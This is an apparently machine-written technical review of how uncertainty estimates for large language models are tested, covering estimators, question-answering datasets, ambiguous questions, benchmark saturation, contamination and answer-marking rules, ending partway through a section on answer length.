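# Benchmarks and Datasets for Testing Uncertainty Estimates in Large Language Models, from Single Questions to Multi-Turn Conversations

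## What it means to test a model's uncertainty

Uncertainty quantification (UQ) attaches a measure, usually a number, to a language model's output to show how unsure the model is about it. Language models' wrong answers tend to read as fluently as their right ones, and a score that tracks the chance of error lets a system treat the two differently. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest arrangement, in which the system replies "I do not know" when the uncertainty is above a threshold. Other systems look the answer up, pass the question to a stronger model or call in a person. A UQ test measures whether the score is good enough for such uses.

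A model's confidence is a score from 0 to 1 for how likely a particular answer is to be correct. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which GPT-4o mini was asked for the digit in the seventh decimal place of the square root of 2. It answered 6, but the correct digit is 5. If the model had also given a confidence of 0.9, this one error would prove little about whether its confidence scores are reliable, because one in ten answers with that score should be wrong.

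A test therefore needs many cases, and five parts:

- questions
- the model's answers
- correctness labels, which mark each answer right or wrong
- confidence scores
- a metric that compares the scores with the labels

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, provide an example of each part of such a test. They put 500 questions from each of four question sets to four models. Another model, GPT-5.1, graded the free-form answers against reference answers. They used 24 estimators, which are methods that produce a confidence or uncertainty score. The metrics measured whether confidence matched observed accuracy and whether right answers received higher confidence than wrong ones. A fault in any one part can look like a fault in another. For example, if the grading model rejects correct answers because of their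 wording, measured accuracy drops and a sound confidence score looks overconfident.

### Confidence, uncertainty and the sources of doubt

Confidence is measured for a single answer, while uncertainty is measured for the question and takes into account every answer the model might give. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes confidence in an answer s to a question x as C(x, s), and uncertainty as U(x). A common choice for U(x) is entropy, the sum of −p log p over the possible answers, where p is the probability of each answer. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

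Uncertainty about a question can differ from confidence in a particular answer. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of France, puts probability 0.9 on Paris and 0.1 on London. Its uncertainty is low, with an entropy of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for an even split. But systems often draw the answer at random from the model's distribution, and about one draw in ten will be London, which deserves a confidence of only 0.1. A score for the question alone would not flag that answer. If a model instead puts 0.6 on one answer and spreads the other 0.4 evenly over a hundred alternatives, entropy rises to about 2.5, although the leading answer may still be reasonable to accept.

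A correctness label applies to one answer, so anyone who tests an uncertainty score has to decide which answer the score represents and how to convert it into a confidence. For methods that produce uncertainty scores, Wang and Zhang generated the answer separately, with almost no randomness, and set aside 50 examples from each question set for tuning steps such as this conversion. Researchers use "uncertainty" and "confidence" loosely, and Shorinwa and colleagues themselves treat uncertainty and lack of confidence as mostly interchangeable, so readers of published results should check which of the two a score measures.

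A second distinction is between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the world, and more training would not remove it. Liu and colleagues give the example "What is the capital of this country?", which nobody can answer without knowing which country the speaker means. Tomorrow's temperature is another example. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, as with the square root of 2, and more data or a reference source can reduce it. A model should ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous, and search for the answer or decline to give one when it lacks knowledge.

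### How the main estimators work

**Token probability.** A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the question and the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer:

p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | s₁, x) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, however sound the answer is. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35. Many implementations therefore take the geometric mean, which is 0.9 in this example, though *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) notes that this correction has little theoretical justification. It also doesn't fix a deeper problem: "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" split the probability between them, so a model can look unsure of the answer when only the wording is uncertain. The score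 can also be too high after an early mistake, because every later token may be highly probable given the wrong start.

**Self-consistency** testing asks a model the same question several times and counts how often the answers agree. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, the 2022 paper that introduced the method, aimed mainly to improve accuracy, but it also found that agreement correlated with accuracy and proposed low agreement as a sign of low confidence. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) defines the score as the share of answers that match the main answer, counting the main answer along with K extra samples. If three of four extra samples match, confidence is 4/5, or 0.8. Because the main answer always matches itself, the score with four extra samples can take only five values and never falls below 0.2. A more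 serious weakness is that a model can repeat the same error every time. When Shorinwa and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4 what happened to Google in June 2007, it kept giving the same false answer, that the company had announced Android that month.

Kuhn and colleagues designed semantic entropy to deal with the phrasing problem. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes entropy over the groups. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other, which a small language model trained to detect entailment checks. In their worked example, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 when these count as three different answers and falls to 0.33 when the first two are merged.

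Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a discrete version that uses only the share of samples in each group, so it works without token probabilities. Across 30 combinations of task and model, with ten samples per question, the standard method reached an average AUROC (the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer outranks a randomly chosen wrong one) of 0.790, against 0.691 for ordinary entropy. The grouping step can make mistakes. For a question about the launch of a television service, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and so flagged a correct answer as unreliable. Like self-consistency, the method misses errors that a model repeats consistently.

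To measure **verbalized confidence**, the tester asks the model for a number or a phrase such as "fairly sure". The replies cluster between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five, according to Shorinwa and colleagues, and they may reflect a style of speaking learned in training more than the chance of being right. When Wang and Zhang had models reason first and then state a confidence, average AUROC was 72 out of 100, and combining five such replies raised it to 81. Combining replies did not always improve calibration. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, GPT-5-mini was right about 95% of the time, and the confidence it stated in single replies matched that accuracy to within about one percentage point on average. Combining replies widened the gap to almost eleven points, probably because a few stray answers lowered the confidence.

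Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question with the model's own proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. The score, **P(True)**, is the probability the model assigns to option (A), taken from its output distribution rather than its written response. Without worked examples in the prompt, calibration was poor and scores were typically near 50%. Adding twenty examples improved calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before the question also helped, mostly on short-answer tasks. The models dated from 2022 and had at most 52 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

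The methods differ in what they demand from whoever runs the test:

| Estimator | Access needed | Cost beyond the answer itself |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | Almost none |
| Self-consistency | Text only | Several more answers, plus a check of which ones match |
| Semantic entropy | Text and token probabilities; text only for the discrete version | Often five to ten more answers, plus comparisons by a small model |
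| Verbalized confidence | Text only | A few more tokens, or one follow-up prompt |
| P(True) | Probability of one token | One short follow-up prompt; more if the prompt includes other samples |

Access to the model often determines which method can be used, since many commercial models do not expose their token probabilities. Wang and Zhang found no overall winner among the text-only methods. These methods are hard to compare on calibration because many sampling methods, including semantic entropy, do not produce a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as a probability. Any calibration figure for them therefore partly measures how their scores were converted. Comparing how well each method ranks right answers above wrong ones is fairer, because the conversion does not change the ranking.

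### What happens when questions are ambiguous

Most of these estimators rest on the assumption that a model without the answer will spread its probability and vary its replies. Questions can break that assumption in two ways, and *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset of 539 sets of three related questions to separate them. The first question in each set has a single correct answer. The second accepts any of several correct answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third lacks a detail that a person would need to answer it.

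One study tested 16 estimators on five models and measured how well each estimator's scores identified the answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Every estimator did worse on question sets that went beyond single-answer questions. Semantic entropy fell from 0.589 on single-answer questions to 0.429 on those with several valid answers, and to 0.444 on a mixture of single-answer and ambiguous questions. Verbalized confidence fell furthest on questions with several valid answers, from 0.611 to 0.262.

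The two kinds of question shift the scores in opposite directions. If a question has N equally good answers, a capable model may give each a probability of 1/N, so its measured uncertainty is high even though any of them would be acceptable. When a question was ambiguous, models usually chose one reading and answered it consistently, so their measured uncertainty was low. The second result depends partly on the marking, because the judge counted a reply to an ambiguous question as correct only if the model asked for clarification. The models almost never did, so nearly all those replies counted as errors that a good score had to flag. The study also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and may notice a missing detail more often.

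These cases don't fit the two traditional categories well. Goloburda and colleagues point out that ambiguity is reducible, because a clarifying question can resolve it, and that a choice of valid answers is hardly noise. The label can also depend on how uncertainty is defined mathematically. The 2024 paper *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* shows that semantic entropy is exactly the aleatoric part of total uncertainty when the model is fixed, yet Farquhar and colleagues use the same quantity to detect answers a model has made up. It is safer for a test to record what makes each question hard than to infer the source of uncertainty from the score.

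### Beyond the single question

Everything so far concerns one question and one answer, and describing longer interactions requires three more terms. A turn is one message from the user or the environment together with the model's response. A session is one conversation, and a user may have many sessions with the same model. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by editing files and running programs, and a trajectory is the full sequence of actions it takes during one task, with the observations it receives. If a user asks about a medicine, then corrects a detail and asks again in a second message, the session has two turns. A new conversation a week later is another session. A single request to repair a program may start a trajectory of forty turns without any further message from the user.

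In a survey that first appeared in December 2024, Shorinwa and colleagues reported that they knew of no dataset for testing uncertainty quantification in "multi-episode interaction". The phrase is ambiguous. In their discussion of robots, an episode is one sub-task of a longer task, such as dicing vegetables before frying them. When they discuss datasets, they ask for the history of interaction between a user and a model, which could mean many turns in one session or many sessions over months. Each reading calls for a different dataset. They object that existing methods score each episode separately and so treat the model's uncertainty as independent of what came before, which it rarely is in practice. This objection holds for every reading.

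The survey also notes that the field had no widely accepted UQ benchmark, despite some attempts to build one. It calls for benchmarks that test three properties of a score: calibration, tightness and interpretability. Calibration is agreement between confidence and observed accuracy. Tightness, which the survey pairs with conservativeness, concerns excess caution. For example, a method that lists every possible answer will always include the right one, but the list is too broad to be useful. Interpretability is whether a person can read the score correctly and act well on it.

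They also warned that a benchmark can pull research away from practical concerns by reducing progress to beating earlier work on one metric. The results of Goloburda and colleagues show how that could happen. On single-answer questions, the best of their 16 estimators was semantic density, which scores an answer by how closely other samples agree with it in meaning. It reached 0.644, against 0.580 for token probability. On the mixture of all three question types, which they consider closest to real use, semantic density dropped to 0.379, while token probability, which takes less computation, scored 0.415.

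## Question-answering datasets used to test confidence

Most tests of confidence take their questions from datasets built to measure ability. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 papers that propose uncertainty quantification methods and found 22 datasets that at least two of the papers used. Seventeen of the 22 test question answering or commonsense reasoning. These datasets are convenient because they include reference answers, which researchers can use to label a model's answers as correct or incorrect. But their builders chose the answer format and difficulty to measure ability, and both affect what a confidence test can show.

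| Dataset | Size | Answer format | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | About 95,000 questions | Short text | Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born? |
| Natural Questions | About 323,000 search queries | Short text or a passage | Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics? |
| SciQ | About 13,700 questions | Four options | What is the least dangerous radioactive decay? |
| MMLU | About 14,000 test questions in 57 subjects | Four options | What is the embryological origin of the hyoid bone? |
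| TruthfulQA | 817 questions | Free text or options | What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot? |
| GSM8K | About 8,500 problems, 1,319 of them for testing | A number, after written steps | Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. How many in total? |
| HotpotQA | About 113,000 questions | Short text, or yes or no | Were Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood of the same nationality? |
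| StrategyQA | 2,780 questions | Yes or no | Did Aristotle use a laptop? |
| WikiBio | About 728,000 biographies; UQ papers often use 238 | A passage | Write a Wikipedia-style passage about a named person |
| CalibratedMath | 21 kinds of arithmetic task | A number and a stated confidence | What is 952 − 55? |

### What each kind of question tests

**Factual recall.** Trivia enthusiasts wrote the questions in TriviaQA, which comes with documents that contain the answers. Researchers testing uncertainty estimates usually leave the documents out so the model must answer from memory. *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (2024) uses TriviaQA with CoQA, where the model reads a passage first, to cover both recall and reading.

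Natural Questions consists of real Google searches. Devic and colleagues checked whether each of 22 datasets had a link to a real task, realistic inputs and questions that people find hard. Only Natural Questions and its open version, which omits the source documents, met all three criteria. They point out that someone who needs the answer to a TriviaQA question is probably in a contest that forbids language models. None of the 22 datasets covers decisions where a bad answer would do harm. Factual questions made up only 6.3% of queries in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

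**Multiple choice.** Fifteen of the 22 datasets have a fixed list of answers, counting classification tasks such as sentiment analysis. This format makes confidence easy to compute, because the model's probabilities for the answer letters form a complete distribution and differences in wording don't matter. But a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so some correct answers have very low confidence, which limits how well any score can rank right answers above wrong ones. The list is also guaranteed to include the right answer, while users rarely provide such a list with their questions.

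TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, such as health myths, with questions in 38 categories. It is useful for finding errors that a model makes confidently and repeatedly, which self-consistency and semantic entropy miss.

Some datasets use questions that take several steps of reasoning. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. StrategyQA questions leave the steps unstated. To answer "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", the model has to work out that it should compare Aristotle's dates with the invention of the laptop. These datasets test whether a model's confidence reflects the way errors build up over several steps. If each of five steps independently has a 95% chance of being right, the final answer has only a 77% chance. StrategyQA tests this only coarsely, because its questions are yes-or-no and random guessing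 gets about half of them right.

**Long text.** A biography can be mostly right and still contain several false statements, so a single label for the whole passage doesn't show which statements are wrong. In *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), Manakul, Liusie and Gales had GPT-3 write passages about 238 people from WikiBio, and human annotators marked each of the 1,908 sentences as accurate, slightly inaccurate or badly inaccurate. But Xia and colleagues note that methods that split a long answer into parts ignore how the parts depend on one another. For example, if a biography gives the wrong profession early on, later sentences may repeat the mistake.

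**Stated confidence in arithmetic.** CalibratedMath is the only dataset in the table designed to test confidence. Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced it in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022). They trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction, then tested it on multiplication and division and on questions with many valid answers, such as naming any number below a given one. Arithmetic is practical for this purpose because the labels are reliable and testers can generate new problems at will, using longer numbers to make them harder.

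The choice of dataset can reverse a comparison between estimators. Xia and colleagues ran the same methods on several datasets with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the best method was to ask the model for its confidence in a second message. On TriviaQA, that method was among the worst, and the best was to check whether sampled answers entailed one another. Entailment-based methods also led on GSM8K, where the 20% of answers with the highest confidence were all correct. These results come from one model that also graded its own answers, so they are weak evidence for which method is best, but the reversal is a good reason not to trust a ranking from one dataset.

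### The lack of ambiguous questions

Builders of datasets that measure ability try to remove ambiguity, because a capable model can be marked wrong for a reasonable reply when a question has no single clear answer. Xia and colleagues complain that this leaves little aleatoric uncertainty for a UQ method to detect. The review by Devic and colleagues supports them, finding that only AmbigQA, of the 22 datasets, included such uncertainty on purpose. On the other 21, an estimator can do well by treating any variation in a model's answers as a lack of knowledge.

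Xia and colleagues set three requirements for a dataset built to test uncertainty:

- several types of task, including general questions, mathematics and translation
- difficulty that ranges from simple to extremely hard
- control over how ambiguous each question is

Their own account shows why the third requirement needs a careful definition. They attribute more aleatoric uncertainty to GSM8K than to TriviaQA because a model can write out its reasoning in many ways. But each GSM8K problem has only one correct number, whichever way the model reaches it.

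The question sets from Goloburda and colleagues, described above, come closest to meeting the third requirement. Each set starts from a question with a list of correct answers. GPT-5 rewrote this question into three versions: one that only one answer fits, one that accepts any answer on the list, and an ambiguous one made by removing a key detail from the single-answer version. Human annotators checked every version, and a set stayed in the dataset only if all three passed. Because the versions share a subject, a change in the score is more likely to come from the ambiguity than from the topic. However, the dataset covers only short factual questions, so it does not meet the first requirement.

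Other datasets include deliberate ambiguity of different kinds:

- **AmbigQA** (2020) has about 14,000 questions from the open version of Natural Questions, with the possible readings and the answer to each. An example is when the first Harry Potter film came out, which depends on whether the user means the London premiere or the general release.
- **MAQA** (2025) has questions with several correct answers, such as the components of the fire triangle.
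- **EverGreenQA** (2025) tests whether a model recognizes that the answer to a question will change with time.
- **FolkTexts** (2024) asks for predictions about individuals from US census data. People with the same recorded features can have different outcomes, so the right response is a probability.

Liu and colleagues also list AmbigInst, which contains ambiguous instructions, Abg-SciQA, which contains ambiguous science questions, and ParaRel, which has 328 phrasings of 38 factual relations. Unlike the ambiguous datasets, ParaRel varies the wording while keeping the answer the same, so a good confidence score should change little between phrasings.

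Some datasets include unanswerable questions, which a model should decline to answer. In SQuAD 2.0 (2018), each question comes with a short passage, which contains the answer to about 100,000 of the questions but not to more than 50,000 others. Crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable questions to look plausible. For example, one question is what a 1937 treaty on whaling was called. The passage mentions the treaty without naming it, then names a 1940 law that a model could mistake for the answer. SelfAware (2023) has no passages and mixes 2,337 answerable questions with 1,032 that nobody can answer, such as what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050.

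SQuAD 2.0 tests whether a model can detect that a source lacks the answer, which matters when a system looks up documents before replying. SelfAware tests whether a model can identify questions that nobody can answer. Many of these questions are speculative or philosophical, so a confidence score could separate them from ordinary trivia by style alone. A tester can check for this by measuring performance on the answerable questions separately.

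### Why estimators fail when several answers are valid

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, give a mathematical explanation of why estimators do well on TriviaQA and badly on questions with several valid answers. They compare a true distribution over answers, p*, with the model's distribution, p. Total uncertainty is the cross-entropy between the two, which splits into two parts:

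CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

H(p*), the entropy of the true answers, is the aleatoric part. KL(p* ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p* log(p*/p) over the answers. It is the epistemic part because it measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one, and it is zero when the two match.

If a question has one right answer, H(p*) is zero and the epistemic part reduces to −log p(right answer). High entropy then always implies epistemic uncertainty. For example, if a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.50, and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.22 if the first answer is right and 1.61 if the second is.

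Low entropy is a less certain sign, because a model can be confidently wrong. A model with a low average loss cannot be confidently wrong very often, however, since each such error is expensive. Let L be the average loss, P the share of questions on which entropy is below some threshold, and γ the lowest probability that the top answer can have at that threshold. Tomov and colleagues prove that, among the low-entropy answers, the share with epistemic uncertainty of at most −log γ is no smaller than

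1 − L / (−log(1 − γ) × P)

With γ = 0.99, L = 0.5 and P = 0.5, at least 78% of the low-entropy answers have almost no epistemic uncertainty.

These guarantees no longer hold when several answers can be right. Suppose a model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5. Its epistemic uncertainty is zero if both are equally correct, because its distribution then matches the true one, but 0.69 if only one is correct. Any score computed from the model's distribution alone would be the same in both cases. Tomov and colleagues prove that this holds for any distribution and any number of answers.

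Combining several models doesn't solve the problem. The usual measure for such an ensemble is mutual information, which is high when each model is confident but their answers differ. If three models each put all their probability on a different answer, mutual information is at its maximum, even though the average of their predictions is exactly right if the three answers are equally correct.

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true answer distributions for 468 MAQA questions and 2,553 AmbigQA questions. They counted how often English Wikipedia states each correct answer, using a language model to check that each passage stated the fact. For the name of one princess in *Frozen*, they found 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. They then measured how often, of two cases, the one with the higher score also had the higher epistemic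 uncertainty, where 0.5 is chance. The ranges below cover base and instruction-tuned models from three families, with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

| Estimator | TriviaQA | MAQA with true distributions | AmbigQA with true distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Small neural network reading the model's internal activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
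| Mutual information across three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

AmbigQA's figures are higher partly because many of its questions have one dominant answer. On the most ambiguous questions, several estimators did worse than chance. The results barely changed when Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distributions from two other large text collections.

The contrast was sharper in larger models. As the Gemma 3 family grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the score for semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA, where questions have a single answer, but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA, where they have several. Small models often knew none of the answers and guessed widely, so their high entropy reflected ignorance. Larger models knew more of the valid answers, so variation in their replies was less often a sign of ignorance. Testing only on single-answer questions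 would miss this decline and suggest that semantic entropy becomes more useful as models improve.

Whether this matters depends on what a system uses its score for. Tomov and colleagues measure how closely a model's distribution matches the frequency of facts in Wikipedia, and they acknowledge that nobody has shown that models approach this distribution even with unlimited data. A model that gives Elsa a probability of 0.99 and Anna 0.01 would have an epistemic uncertainty of about 0.9. Almost all of its answers would still be correct, so a system that only decides whether to accept an answer doesn't need to reject Elsa.

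Goloburda and colleagues tested that decision more directly, by marking any valid answer as correct. Semantic entropy then lost more than a quarter of its score but stayed well above chance. They also tested verbalized confidence, which Tomov and colleagues did not, and its performance depended heavily on the model. On questions with several valid answers, it remained competitive for GPT-4.1 but collapsed for Llama 3.3 70B. The impossibility proof doesn't cover verbalized confidence, because a model's statement about its knowledge can depend on more than the distribution of its answers.

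### Saturation and contamination

A confidence test needs wrong answers, and strong models now give few of them on the older datasets. At 98% accuracy, 1,000 questions produce only 20 errors, so each error accounts for 0.05 of AUROC. Moving two errors from the top of the confidence ranking to the bottom would raise AUROC by 0.10, as much as the average advantage of semantic entropy over ordinary entropy in the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues. Calibration also becomes too easy, because a system that gave every answer a confidence of 0.98 would be perfectly calibrated on such a test without identifying any of the errors.

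Some of the 20 errors may be correct answers that were marked wrong. *KAIO* (2025), which introduces a set of harder Korean questions, argues that above about 80% accuracy the remaining errors often come from ambiguous questions and inconsistent labels. If half the recorded errors were mislabeled correct answers, a score that ranks real errors with an AUROC of 0.90, but cannot distinguish the mislabeled answers from other correct ones, would have a measured AUROC of only 0.70.

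Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation across 60 language benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest level that anyone has observed. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best model with the expected noise in that gap:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

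S is 1 when the scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Nearly half of the benchmarks were saturated. Saturation was more common among older benchmarks and less common among those curated by experts. Keeping the test questions private made little difference, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks did so, too few for a firm conclusion.

The index measures how well a benchmark separates models, but a UQ test is limited by the number of errors the tested model makes. If the five best models all score 60%, the benchmark does not separate them, but each model still makes plenty of errors that can be used to test a confidence score.

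By that measure the state of the common datasets varies:

- **MMLU.** According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), the best score rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 91.8% in late 2024, above an estimated 89.8% for human experts, and sites that republish benchmark results now leave MMLU out of their scoring. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) adds that the reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no MMLU score, though a developer can have other reasons to omit one. Because the dataset is large, 91.8% still leaves more than 1,100 errors, spread over 57 subjects.
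- **SciQ.** Even the 8-billion-parameter model that Xia and colleagues tested in 2025 scored about 95%. The standard test set has 1,000 questions, so about 50 errors remain.
- **GSM8K.** Several developers had reported scores above 95% by 2024, which leaves fewer than 70 errors among the 1,319 test problems.

Many researchers avoid the shortage by testing smaller models. Xia and colleagues used one model with 8 billion parameters, and Tomov and colleagues used models with up to 14 billion in their main experiments. But the trend across the Gemma family shows that findings from small models may not hold for large ones, and can even be the opposite of what is true for them.

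Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data. It makes the model's confidence look more reliable than it will be on new questions, because the model is both confident and right when it has memorized an answer. For example, a model might have memorized the answers to 300 of 1,000 questions and answer all 300 correctly with a confidence of 0.99. If its average confidence on the other 700 is 0.90 and its accuracy is 70%, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points on those questions, but by only about 14 points over the whole set. Contamination can also inflate AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above errors. If AUROC is 0.60 on the new questions and the memorized answers all rank above the errors, the overall AUROC is 0.75.

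The best-known check for contamination uses new questions of the same kind. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote roughly 1,200 problems to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while many of the strongest showed little difference. The study measured accuracy, but testers can use the same design for confidence by comparing calibration on the old and new problems. A wider gap between confidence and accuracy on the new problems would suggest that memorization had improved the calibration score on the old ones.

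### Choosing a dataset

It makes sense to count the model's errors on a subset of the questions before spending money on estimators that sample many answers per question. With 200 errors, each one accounts for only 0.005 of AUROC. If a dataset cannot produce that many errors, harder questions will help more than a better metric.

For factual recall, the open version of Natural Questions is more realistic, while TriviaQA makes it easier to compare results with earlier papers. MMLU suits methods that need a fixed list of options. TruthfulQA is worth adding when the main concern is confidently repeated errors, though a strong model will make few errors on its 817 questions. GSM8K now suits mainly small models. For stronger ones, freshly generated arithmetic in the style of CalibratedMath avoids both saturation and contamination. WikiBio is the natural starting point for long answers, provided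 that annotators label the tested model's own sentences, since the existing labels apply only to GPT-3's passages.

For ambiguous or unanswerable questions, the choice of dataset depends on how the system will use the confidence score. The question sets from Goloburda and colleagues suit a system that must accept an answer, reject it or ask for clarification. The distributions from Tomov and colleagues suit research on distinguishing a model's ignorance from real ambiguity in the question. SQuAD 2.0 suits systems that answer from documents, and SelfAware suits those that should admit when a question has no known answer. A general test should include at least one single-answer dataset and one ambiguous dataset and report their results separately, since an average could hide the drop from 0.91 to 0.55 seen for semantic entropy on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model.

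## Deciding which answers count as correct

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that nobody can observe how uncertain a model ought to be. A test therefore has to compare confidence scores with correctness labels. Labels are easy to assign for multiple-choice questions. For free text, the tester needs a correctness function, a rule that compares the model's answer with a reference answer and returns right or wrong. An agent's intermediate steps often have no reference answer.

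### Five ways to mark an answer

- **Exact match** accepts an answer only if it is the same text as the reference, usually after removing capitals and punctuation.
- **Word overlap** counts shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Dividing its length by the length of the answer gives precision, dividing by the length of the reference gives recall, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. SQuAD F1 ignores word order and articles such as "the". ROUGE-2 and BLEU look for shared runs of words.
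- **Embedding similarity** uses a small language model to turn both texts into vectors and measures how close they are. BERTScore does this word by word, and SentenceBERT does it for the whole text.
- **A model judge** reads the question, the reference and the answer, and replies whether the two answers mean the same.
- **Human marking** gives people the same three texts and the same task.

Suppose the question asks for the capital of France and the reference answer is "Paris". One model replies "Paris" and another replies with a full sentence.

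| Correctness function | "Paris" | "The capital of France is Paris." |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| SQuAD F1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 1 | 1 |
| ROUGE-2 or BLEU, in common software | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding similarity | 1 | Lower, by an amount that depends on the embedding model |
| Competent judge, model or human | Right | Right |

The sentence has six words, one of which matches, so its ROUGE-L precision is 1/6, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 2/7. ROUGE-2 and BLEU are zero because widely used code returns zero whenever either text is shorter than two words for ROUGE-2 or four for BLEU. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) describes this quirk. Most reference answers in these datasets have one or two words.

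Most of these scores need a threshold to become labels. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". Kuhn and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 with ROUGE-L F1, which would mark this answer wrong. Farquhar and colleagues used 0.3 with SQuAD F1, which would mark it correct, but adding the word "city" after "capital" would lower its score to 0.29, below the threshold. Overlap scores can also mark wrong answers correct. If the reference were the full sentence, "The capital of France is London" would score 0.83 on ROUGE-L F1.

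A judge usually compares the two answers without judging the facts itself. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) follows this practice and describes two ways to get one label per question. A tester can mark a single answer generated without randomness, or mark all 20 sampled answers and take the majority label. The two methods can give different labels, so a paper should state which it used.

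The choice of correctness function can greatly change measured accuracy. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), a word-overlap rule marked 25.9% of a model's answers to 790 questions as correct and 36.5% as ambiguous, while a model judge marked 54.6% as correct. The AUROC of one uncertainty score changed only from 0.571 to 0.599, but the difference between average confidence and accuracy would shift by almost 29 percentage points.

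### How answer length can reorder the estimators

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of correctness function also changes which UQ method looks best. They ran eight UQ methods on four models of about 7 billion parameters and four datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open (the open version of Natural Questions) and SimpleQA. They marked the same answers with seven correctness functions. The prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which made many answers resemble the longer one in the Paris example. The ranking of the UQ methods changed with the correctness function.

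Their proof explains when this happens. Let *a* be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and *b* the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the marking errors have nothing to do with the confidence scores, their result simplifies to:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

The last factor is the same for every estimator, so random errors move all the scores towards 0.5 without changing their order, provided that a + b is greater than 1 and the sample is large. The scores move further when wrong answers are rare, as in the earlier example of a saturated dataset, because mislabeled right answers then make up a larger share of the answers marked wrong.

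The formula fails when errors in marking and the estimator's confidence depend on the same property of an answer. If a correctness function tends to reject right answers that the estimator also scores low, the estimator gets credit for detecting errors that don't exist. Length is one such property, because extra words lower both the probability of the whole answer and its ROUGE-L F1 score.

Suppose a model gives 100 right answers, 60 short and 40 long, and 100 wrong answers, 40 short and 60 long. Method A has a true AUROC of 0.75, and its scores do not depend on length. Method B bases its scores only on length, with short answers scored above long ones, so its true AUROC is 0.60, counting ties as half.

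| Marking | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 40 errors at random | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 40 errors, rejecting every long right answer | 0.68 | 0.86 |

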